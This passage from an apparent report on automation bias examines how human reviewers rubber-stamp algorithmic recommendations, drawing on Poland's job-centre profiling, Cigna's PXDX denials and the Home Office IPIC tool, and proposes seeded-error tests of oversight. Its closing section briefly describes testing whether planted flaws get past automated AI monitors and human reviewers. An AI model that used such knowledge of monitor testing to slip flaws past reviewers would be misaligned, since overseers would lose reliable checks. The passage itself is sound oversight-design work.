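The trial could not show whether fluent prose makes people less critical, because both groups read recommendations from the same chatbot. The worry that it does is common, and NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial calls this a "fluency trap." To test it, researchers would have to present the same errors in smooth and in clumsy prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the concern as plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

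A stronger reason to expect trouble with text is the effort of checking it. The harder it is to verify an AI's output, the more people tend to defer to it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge, and the Beijing clinicians had the scan in front of them. Someone checking an AI-written summary of the benefit rules has to find the rules, read them and decide whether the summary is fair. If that takes too long and she relies on the summary instead, she has no independent evidence that it is fair.

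A text can also contain many errors, whereas a score is a single output. If a page contains three false statements and the reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, she will catch all three only about 34% of the time. With a detection rate that seems good for scans, a reviewer could therefore miss at least one error on most flawed pages.

Omissions may be an even bigger problem. The mammogram readers missed cancers that the AI had not marked, even though the whole image was on the screen. In a text, the missing material isn't on the page. A refusal letter that leaves out the right to appeal reads as smoothly as one that includes it, and only a reviewer who already has that right in mind will notice. Omissions in prose seem likely to be at least as hard to catch as those in images, though no experiment described here measured this.

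In some ways, text is easier to review than a score. A chatbot can give reasons that a knowledgeable person can check, whereas a bare score comes without reasons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* starts from this possibility and compares different formats of explanation, which earlier research had neglected. A reviewer can also fix one sentence of a draft and keep the rest. Millions of users have easily spotted factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, as the article in The Parliament Magazine notes, but nobody knows how many errors they missed.

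Vaccaro and colleagues found gains in creative tasks, which is encouraging for people who write with AI. But these gains are weak evidence that people review AI output well, because a person can improve a draft's style or argument without noticing a false date in it.

Researchers can test only some of what matters in prose this way, because the experiments need an agreed answer. They could plant a misquoted verse in an AI-drafted sermon and count how many ministers catch it. It would be much harder to score whether the sermon offers comfort too quickly, since two careful ministers might disagree about that even if neither was deferring to the AI.

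## How rubber-stamping shows in the records of real systems

In a laboratory, researchers know which outputs are wrong. An auditor at a benefits office usually doesn't, and has to rely on computer records, such as when a clerk opened a file, when she decided, and what she typed. These records can show that reviewers are not examining cases, but rarely why. A clerk who trusts the software too much may produce the same records as one who has no time to read, or one whose manager expects her to approve everything.

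### What an auditor can look for

Time per case is the easiest sign to measure. An auditor can compare it with the time needed to read the documents. Averages can mislead, though, because a clerk who leaves a file open over lunch appears to have studied it for an hour, and some claims are simple. The auditor can also check whether longer files take longer. A clerk who spends 20 seconds on both a two-page file and a sixty-page one is probably looking only at the recommendation. Many systems also log which documents a user opened, which is better evidence than timing.

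The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. Although it is easy to count, it is hard to interpret until the auditor breaks it down by reviewer. If the office allocates files at random, all its clerks should meet about the same number of errors. If one clerk overrides 4% of recommendations and her colleagues override almost none, either she is rejecting good recommendations or they are approving bad ones. Rereading some of her overrides should show which.

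Identical justifications are another sign. Two hundred approvals that all read "documents checked, criteria met" contain no evidence that anyone checked a document. But reviewers who did check may also write identical justifications, because similar cases have similar reasons and lawyers often advise staff to use standard phrases. A better test is whether a justification mentions a fact from the file that the software's output did not contain.

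The auditor should also read the manual and try the screens to see whether the system requires extra work only from people who reject its recommendations. For example, if a clerk with forty files an hour can accept a recommendation with one click but must spend three minutes explaining a rejection, each rejection takes the time of two other files. She then has a reason to accept even when she has doubts. Agencies can defend the requirement because explanations help them find the software's errors.

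None of these signs is conclusive alone, but together they can show that a decision is human in name only. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions people make under the influence of a system's recommendations. Where operators rely heavily on those recommendations, it wants organisations to assume the system is acting on its own and to arrange oversight accordingly.

### Reading an override rate

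An accurate system needs few overrides, so a low override rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping. An auditor also has to know how often the system is wrong.

Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 400 (4%) are wrong, and reviewers override 60 (0.6%). Even if every override was right, the reviewers missed 340 errors, and their detection rate was only 15%. If only 40 of the overrides were right, the detection rate was 10%, and the reviewers also overrode 20 correct outputs.

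If the system made fewer errors, the same 60 overrides could reflect excellent reviewing. The highest possible detection rate is the override rate divided by the error rate, capped at 100%.

| System's error rate | Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Most that 60 overrides could correct | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 4% | 400 | 60 | 15% |
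| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

These figures are only upper limits. In every row, the reviewers might have caught nothing and rejected 60 correct outputs.

An auditor has to estimate the error rate from a sample, which may leave a wide range. Four errors in 100 files could mean a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. If reviewers override 0.6% of cases, they catch at most 60% of errors at the lower rate and at most 6% at the higher rate. An office that wants a firmer answer can measure detection directly by giving reviewers cases with known errors.

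High agreement is also weak evidence of automation bias. The EDPS gives the example of HART, which Durham police in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. It may be one, but officers who had carefully examined each suspect's record would also have agreed with an accurate tool most of the time.

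### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

Poland's job centres used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software turned the answers to 24 questions into a score. Eight answers came from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex and length of unemployment. A counsellor interviewed the person and chose the other sixteen from fixed lists that the person did not see.

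The scores determined what help people could apply for. About a third were placed in the third profile, for those with the lowest "employment potential", and lost access to all the regular programmes. They could in theory still use two optional programmes and some outsourced services, but few job centres offered them. Nobody could appeal against a profile.

Counsellors were the safeguard, because they could change the profile that the software had calculated. According to ministry figures, 49.3% of them had done so at least once, but profiles were changed in only 0.58% of cases, so hardly any counsellors did it often.

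Disagreeing with the system took more work than agreeing with it. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and a message highlighted in green reminded her that the system recorded all changes. According to the ministry's manual, she could change the result if she sensed a discrepancy between the unemployed person's attitude and his answers, which was more a check on his honesty than on the scoring.

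Counsellors had little time for either check. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors sometimes skipped questions and filled in the answers themselves.

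Nobody knows the tool's error rate, and it would be hard to establish because "employment potential", unlike income in a benefit claim, can't be measured independently. If the tool was wrong in 4% of cases, counsellors corrected at most 14.5% of its errors. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the country's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and capable of discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to fall into the third profile. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change it. This indirect evidence makes it hard to believe that counsellors made few changes because the profiles were nearly always right.

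The 0.58% also leaves out corrections counsellors made before the software produced a result. If someone said he would move abroad for work if the pay was good, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willingness to move. The list of 22 obstacles to employment did not include homelessness. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" when the main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" when the main problem was hygiene. Counsellors could therefore influence a profile through the answers they chose, without overriding the result. This did not necessarily help the unemployed person. One strategy counsellors described was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

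This is therefore a poor example of automation bias. The later study *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. It attributes the reluctance partly to policy and to the way job centres worked, and also describes staff who worked around the system without openly correcting it. AlgorithmWatch says that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

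Some counsellors may still have deferred to the score because they believed it. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer's result decided the outcome in many areas but was only one part of a broader assessment in others, a difference that a national average hides. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the same tool, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how well frontline staff oversee a system. It criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human cognition. That criticism seems justified here, because a training course on automation bias would have done little for a counsellor who already distrusted the score but had four minutes and a warning on her screen.

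Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided which data the tool could use. The low override rate was not the reason for the ruling.

### Cigna's denials in batches

The American health insurer Cigna used a simpler system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which listed the tests and treatments the company accepted for particular illnesses. If a doctor billed for a test that was not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the software marked the claim for denial. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records and use medical judgement.

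The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, investigated Cigna using internal documents and interviews with former staff. It found that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through the PXDX system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of medical review in total, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months.

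Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. This account matters more than the average time, because a doctor could decide quickly after a brief look at a simple file, but one who never opened the file had no way to find an error in it.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because it said the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was the way to find one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. An auditor searching for identical justifications would have missed the second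 refusal, because its reason referred to van Terheyden's own records, and would have had to read the argument to find the flaw.

ProPublica did not publish an error rate for PXDX, and a single successful appeal does not give one. It also could not determine how many claims the system approved and how many it sent to doctors for denial. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If he is right, many of the denials may have been correct under the patients' policies, but the doctors' signatures are not evidence that they were, because the doctors had not checked.

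The number of appeals would not have settled the question either, because Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Former employees said many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than argue about it.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It said the description of PXDX as letting doctors reject claims without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to give details. The company also said the reviews took place after treatment, so a denial affected payment, not care. That is a fair point about the immediate medical risk, but a patient who expects a bill may skip the next test.

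The documents support the former employees' account better than Cigna's. A system that only approved claims would not need monthly scorecards of how many cases each doctor had cleared, and former doctors said the scorecards counted denials. Cigna also added a nerve test to the list after a 2014 company presentation estimated that doing so would lead the company to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million.

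PXDX is a clear case of rubber-stamping, but it is hardly evidence of automation bias. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors did not judge the cases, because the process sent them denials for an electronic signature. Better-trained doctors would therefore have had no chance to use their training. Two of the doctors told ProPublica that they thought the system was unfair to patients. Muney said that reviewing each rejection manually would require hiring many more medical directors, so the lack of review was part of how the system saved money.

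Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. According to the blog Crooks and Liars (2023), the plaintiffs included a woman whose doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. The complaint called PXDX an "improper scheme" to deny payments automatically and alleged a breach of California competition law. These are allegations, and the docket may show later rulings. SB 1120, a later California law, requires a licensed professional to consider the patient's medical history, and 1.2 seconds is too little time to do that.

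### The Home Office's immigration enforcement tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration case an official should deal with next and what action to consider. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting information about the tool before the Home Office released redacted manuals and training material.

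According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with targets and backlogs will find it easier to accept recommendations than to examine them critically.

The time limits can be interpreted in more than one way. A longer period for changing a rejection makes it easier for an official to switch to the software's recommendation later, but it also lets them correct a mistaken rejection, which might make rejecting feel safer. The shorter period for reversing an acceptance is more worrying, since a wrongly accepted recommendation could lead to enforcement against someone.

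The Home Office disputes that officials are under pressure to agree. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) on the information request, it said that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. After accepting a recommendation, an official still has to enter the action in the main casework system to carry it out. This step gives the official another chance to think, but they may treat it as data entry because they have already accepted the recommendation.

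The two accounts are compatible because an office can have targets for the number of cases its staff complete without having a target for acceptances. If rejecting takes longer than accepting, a target for completed cases indirectly rewards acceptance.

They also disagree about what the tool does. Privacy International says the training material refers to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office says IPIC only helps decide which cases to handle first and never recommends granting or refusing an application or bail. The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation, but its decision was about whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret. It did not test whether officials examined the recommendations.

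There is some evidence from individual cases. In a statement published by Privacy International, representatives of affected migrants said that officials sometimes accepted IPIC recommendations without giving reasons, and that Home Office records of the tool's use lacked detail. If the system doesn't ask for reasons, an auditor would expect careful and careless officials alike to leave them out, and couldn't tell from the records which officials were careful.

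The material that Privacy International describes contains no override rate, time per case or error rate. It shows that officials had an incentive to agree with the software but not how they responded to that incentive, so it cannot establish either rubber-stamping or automation bias. An official who accepts a doubtful recommendation to avoid writing an explanation may not trust the software.

In August 2025, Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on using the tools unlawfully. The Home Office may already have the figures needed to investigate how officials use IPIC. It told the requester that it checks a random sample from the tool's data or rules every year. If that check counts wrong recommendations, investigators could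 compare the result with the share of recommendations that officials reject and work out the maximum number of errors those officials could have caught.

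## Designing a review that catches errors

An agency setting up a review has to decide who will do it, how many cases they will get, what they will see first, what the screen will show and what they must do before approving anything. Researchers have proposed remedies for automation bias at each of these points. A good remedy makes reviewers accept fewer wrong outputs without making them reject many more correct ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that past research has often examined these two effects separately. If a trial reports only how many wrong outputs reviewers accept, reviewers who reject more of everything can appear to have become better at spotting errors.

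### Who reviews

Reviewers who know the subject usually resist wrong advice better. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists got more than twice as many of the misleading cases right as the least experienced did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents at two levels of training, found a larger difference, with the odds of automation bias at the higher level about a tenth of those at the lower level. The sample was small, and the residents read written cases rather than images, so the exact figure may not be reliable.

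Experience does not always protect people from automation bias. In a later study, Mosier found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission, perhaps because they had spent longer with instruments that rarely failed. Experts also cost more, so a benefits office could have clerks review most claims and send those with irregular earnings to a specialist.

A reviewer's knowledge is of little use if her employer discourages her from using it. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices when the figures differed. Staff had the power and understanding to override the system, but management targets rewarded them for sending more notices, and many processed them without proper review. A better screen design would hardly have changed that. The simplest correction is for managers to treat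 a wrong approval as seriously as a wrong override, in appraisals and after a complaint.

### How many cases, and how rare the errors are

A clerk who spends five minutes on each file can read 72 in six hours. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, she will see an error less than once a day. The EDPS notes that vigilance declines when failures are this rare. Breaks and shorter shifts may slow the decline, but they don't give her more practice at finding mistakes.

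Airports deal with the same problem through Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments. The screener learns immediately whether she caught or missed each one. A benefits office could plant three faulty files a day among the clerk's 72. She would then meet nearly four errors a day, and the planted files would take about 15 minutes. The office would have to withdraw any planted refusal before the letter went out, and it could use the same files to measure her detection rate.

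The method may work less well on paperwork. A weapon is visible somewhere in the X-ray image, whereas the clerk may have to compare a payslip with a bank statement to find an error.

### What reviewers see first

A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first tends to look for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to withhold the recommendation until the reviewer has thought about the case. Researchers call this kind of measure a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can go on.

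Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The simpler designs showed the suggestion straight away, while in the forcing designs participants had to either make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it.

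| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | AI, simple design | AI, forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the success rate on the meals where the AI was wrong, and reduced how often participants followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But these participants still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that recording a judgement first works better than a short wait.

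Forcing also helped some people more than others. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking improved at the full task of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved at finding the right ingredient.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. The measures failed most clearly among people who get less enjoyment from thinking. An office can't assume that its reviewers are among the people such measures help.

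Asking for a full judgement first also means that a person does all the work the software was meant to save. The benefits office could ask for only part of the judgement. If the clerk has to enter the claimant's monthly income from the documents before the recommendation appears, she will probably notice the one-off payment that the software miscounted. Before opening a draft letter, she could list what it must contain, which should make a missing right of appeal easier to spot. The meal experiment did not test these shorter versions.

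### What the screen shows

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, even though they seem an obvious remedy. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A similar problem affected the radiologists who followed wrong advice more quickly when the AI highlighted part of the image.

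According to *AI Watchdog*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in five studies, with 731 participants in total, that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this as weighing effort against benefit: people check the AI's answer when doing so is easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

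A designer can test an explanation by asking whether it helps the reviewer check the decision. The message "Income exceeds the limit" explains a refusal but leaves the clerk to find the income record herself. A screen that shows the bank statement with the counted payments marked lets her see an error in seconds. For written text, the equivalent would be a link from each claim to the passage that supports it.

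More information can also change how often people accept advice without helping them judge it better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four displays of advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The simplest gave one overall recommendation, and the others added explanations, separate advice for each type of data, or both. Participants correctly followed or overrode the AI in 61.8% of trials with the simplest display and 66.9% with the fullest.

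The fuller displays raised accuracy by making participants follow the AI more often. None of the four displays helped them tell right advice from wrong. Across all four, participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. They made the right choice in 63.9% of trials, but would have reached 75% by accepting all of the AI's advice.

Displaying the system's confidence likewise doesn't help if reviewers ignore it, as many of the Beijing clinicians did when the software was only 25% confident. *AI Watchdog* reports that showing a partial solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with showing no explanation, but less than showing a complete solution did.

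The wording of the advice may matter more. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* had 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decide whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions again showed no bias.

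A benefits screen could show "two income records conflict" instead of "refuse". This would take longer than approving a refusal, because the clerk would have to work out what the conflict means for the claim. It would also lose some of the benefit of good advice, because people could ignore sound flags as well as biased ones.

A single score hides the facts that a reviewer could check. In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, showing ratings on several factors instead of one overall score helped. A recruiter can check a low rating for experience against the applicant's CV, which she can't do with an overall score of "2 out of 5".

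### What reviewers have to do

Asking for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees makes agreement easier, so the office could ask for one either way. If a one-sentence reason takes 30 seconds to write, reviewers would spend about 17 hours a day covering all 2,000 recommendations, or just over three covering only the 400 refusals. Reviewers will soon paste in a standard phrase unless they have to mention something from the file that the software did not supply.

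Well-chosen questions may work better than a general demand for reasons. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such questions with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps behind it. Before judging them, participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, questions about what would happen if a key step changed, both sets or neither.

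The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both sets gave no further benefit and may have done harm. Yet participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so an organisation that chooses remedies by staff survey could pick the weaker one. The experiment is particularly relevant to people who review text, because earlier research on overreliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions with one right answer.

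Accountability can also make reviewers check more carefully, depending on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people working with an automated aid made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding reviewers accountable for speed would reward them for not checking.

The evidence from professionals is weaker, since imposed accountability made no significant difference to the pilots Mosier and colleagues tested. Telling people they are responsible seems to do even less. BrainFacts reports that stressing users' responsibility for the final hiring decision did not help. The clerk may take accountability more seriously if a supervisor regularly rereads some of her decisions and asks how she reached them. This takes the supervisor's time, and if the questions always concern her overrides,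 they will only make her defensive.

### Warnings and training

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, so many organisations will probably start with warnings and courses. Both are inexpensive, but their results are mixed.

In the hiring experiment *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023), participants who had read about possible system errors checked the applicants' information more intensively, but the link between checking and good choices was only a correlation. Neither warnings nor prompts to verify stopped Skitka's students from following wrong advice. A warning probably helps more if it names a known fault, such as the miscounted one-off payments.

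Training has also shown limited benefits. In Skitka's study, it reduced only the students' errors of commission. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice still lowered the trained doctors' scores, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Medical schools have tried to train people out of other biases, again with mixed success. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after training in cognitive errors and how to counter them. Another experiment taught medical students to apply forcing strategies by themselves, but their errors did not decrease. Neither study involved AI. Building the pause into the screen may be safer than relying on people to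 remember it.

The EDPS recommends showing trainees real cases in which the system failed, and cites research suggesting that direct experience of failures reduces automation bias. The benefits office could collect its software's past mistakes and have new clerks work through them. It would need to update the collection whenever the supplier changed the software, or the clerks would learn to look for errors that no longer occur.

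### Three months outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and commented on its behaviour. By the sixth week, tutors were calling the work boring and tiring. They also didn't know whether their comments changed anything.

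In week 9, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tutors could filter conversations, for example by length | They valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| Tutors could share conversations with each other | They valued the sense of community |
| Tutors received comments on their own reviews | Useful, but they wanted them more often |
| The assistant changed in response to their feedback | They saw more purpose in the work, but it happened only once |
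| Tutors could save conversations for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Tutors could message students | Some used it to correct specific problems, but students couldn't reply |

Letting reviewers choose the most interesting conversations could weaken a review meant to catch errors, because they may never open the dull ones, where mistakes are just as possible. An organisation could let reviewers choose some cases and assign the rest at random.

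The tutors also lacked an agreed idea of what the assistant should do. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to decide what counts as good behaviour, and that no interface can supply this standard. The same applies to most of the remedies above, because a reviewer who has paused, read the sources and questioned the assumptions still needs to know what she is checking for.

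Faas and colleagues studied the quality of the work and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught. The tutors also used the new interface for only about three weeks. But boredom and doubts about whether the work matters could plausibly make attention fade, and a laboratory session is too short to show either. Telling reviewers what happened to the errors they reported is a fairly easy response.

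### What the remedies cost

Almost every remedy that makes people think takes time, and reviewers may resent it. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Participants who liked and trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. Whether reviewers like a procedure is therefore a poor guide to whether it works, although reviewers who hate a procedure will look for ways around it.

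Wrongly rejecting correct AI advice is a more serious problem. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped considerably when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy was almost the same with and without it, so accuracy must have fallen elsewhere. Their averages imply that on meals where the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with the forcing ones.

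The earlier formula for combined accuracy shows when such a trade is worthwhile. If a system is right with probability *p*, a remedy that raises the detection rate by Δ*d* and the false alarm rate by Δ*f* improves accuracy only if:

(1 − *p*)Δ*d* > *p*Δ*f*

In the meal experiment, Δ*d* was about 19 percentage points and Δ*f* about five. With an AI that was right 75% of the time, forcing corrected slightly more errors than it introduced. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the two effects stayed the same, reviewers would correct about ten more errors per 1,000 cases but spoil nearly 50 more correct outputs.

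Trained clerks would probably spoil fewer decisions, and wrongly refusing a claim may do much more harm than wrongly granting one. The benefits office therefore has good reason to use the slow measures only for refusals.

### The remedies ranked by evidence

1. **Reviewers who know the subject.** Several medical experiments agree, although even experts often followed wrong advice and experienced pilots missed more problems.
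2. **Evidence that is quick to check.** Vasconcelos and colleagues' five studies support it, and the hiring experiment points the same way. Explanations that don't make checking easier can do harm.
3. **Making reviewers think before they accept.** The meal and writing experiments support it, but the psychiatric one found no benefit.
4. **Flags instead of recommendations.** The one experiment was large and included clinicians, but it tested a single kind of decision and a biased system.
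5. **Accountability for accuracy.** It worked in a laboratory, but imposing it on pilots had no significant effect.
6. **Training.** It reduced one kind of error in Skitka's students, and the evidence from medicine is mixed.
7. **General warnings.** They increased checking in the hiring experiment and failed to stop Skitka's students from following wrong advice.
8. **Planted errors, breaks, lighter workloads, protection for people who override, and reasons for approvals.** These are sensible responses to known causes of poor review, but none of the trials above tested them as remedies for automation bias.

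## Testing whether the oversight works

A benefits office can give its clerks more time, better screens and a specialist to consult, and still not know how many wrong refusals they catch. An auditor could confirm that these arrangements exist, but to learn whether they work, the office has to give the clerks outputs it knows are wrong and count how many they reject.

### From checklist to experiment

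In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect tests of compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the reviewer has been trained on the system's limits, told about automation bias and given a stop button. An experimenter would observe reviewers for a set period and record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

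Official guidance is closer to a checklist than a test. In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to train reviewers, give them manageable caseloads and log every override with its reasons. It mentions "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information, only as an option. The EDPS (2026) has published a checklist on human intervention. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers trained users, logs, performance indicators and the authority to override. The EDPS also says that how well oversight works depends heavily on how organisations design and carry it out.

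A checklist is still worth completing because it takes little time and exposes some failures immediately. If a clerk's account doesn't let her grant a claim that the software refused, a checklist can reveal this without an experiment. But Cigna could have ticked a box for having a doctor sign every denial, whether or not the doctors had reviewed the claims. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) calls procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability to oversee a system.

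Experiments are harder to arrange. Langer and colleagues point out that they require people trained in research methods, and that results from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since a software update or a change of staff could make an old result worthless. Published research cannot replace these experiments, because most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective, but few small organisations could afford to do this through repeated formal experiments.

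Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", because an organisation can always defend its arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. An office can guard against this by writing down a pass mark before the test. Failure to meet that mark would also be easier to prove in court than a reviewer's state of mind.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But an office can complete a checklist perfectly and still catch few errors, and this rule would not prompt an experiment there. It would be safer to base the decision on the severity of the possible harm, with at least a small experiment wherever someone could lose their income or home because of a missed error.

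### How to seed errors

The office can measure the detection rate directly by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. An override rate only sets an upper limit on the detection rate.

The office starts with a claim for which a specialist has worked out the correct outcome from the documents, without seeing the software's recommendation. It keeps that version as a reference and changes only one thing in a copy, because a clerk who rejects a file with three errors may have noticed only the easiest one. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, begins with the same steps.

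The most realistic mistakes to plant are those the software has already made, such as counting a one-off payment as monthly income. The office should plant each type about as often as it occurs, or report the results for each type separately. If half the planted mistakes are misspelled names, which are easy to spot, the test will overstate how well the clerks catch the software's mistakes.

Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a refusal letter that doesn't mention the right to appeal. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were passages Litvak had deleted. People may miss different things, but a test with only inserted mistakes could not show whether they overlook omissions. Litvak also doesn't know how his mix of errors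 compares with the mix in real papers, and any office that invents its errors instead of collecting real ones will have the same problem.

The office also has to choose how often a seeded error appears. People are more likely to miss rare things, so a high rate will make the clerks seem more vigilant than they normally are, but a low rate makes the test slow. If 5% of files contain a seeded error, a clerk who reads 72 files a day will take about 17 working days to read the 1,200 files needed for 60 errors. At 1%, the clerk will have to read 6,000 files, which will take about 83 working days.

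The clerks should receive these files during ordinary work, with their usual quota. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts that contained a planted wrong figure. When it could look up one line of the source accounts, it caught a third of the errors, and with nine lookups it caught them all. A clerk's score will probably also depend on how much she has time to check, though the experiment did not involve people.

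If software decides which files the clerks see, test errors should be added before that step. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Suppose 60% of wrong refusals reach a clerk and she catches 55% of those. The office then catches 33% of its wrong refusals, while a test of the clerk alone would give 55%.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of end-to-end test for companies where AI agents do much of the research. The test would measure the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They found that companies had begun to test the monitors this way, but none had published a comparable test of the reviewers.

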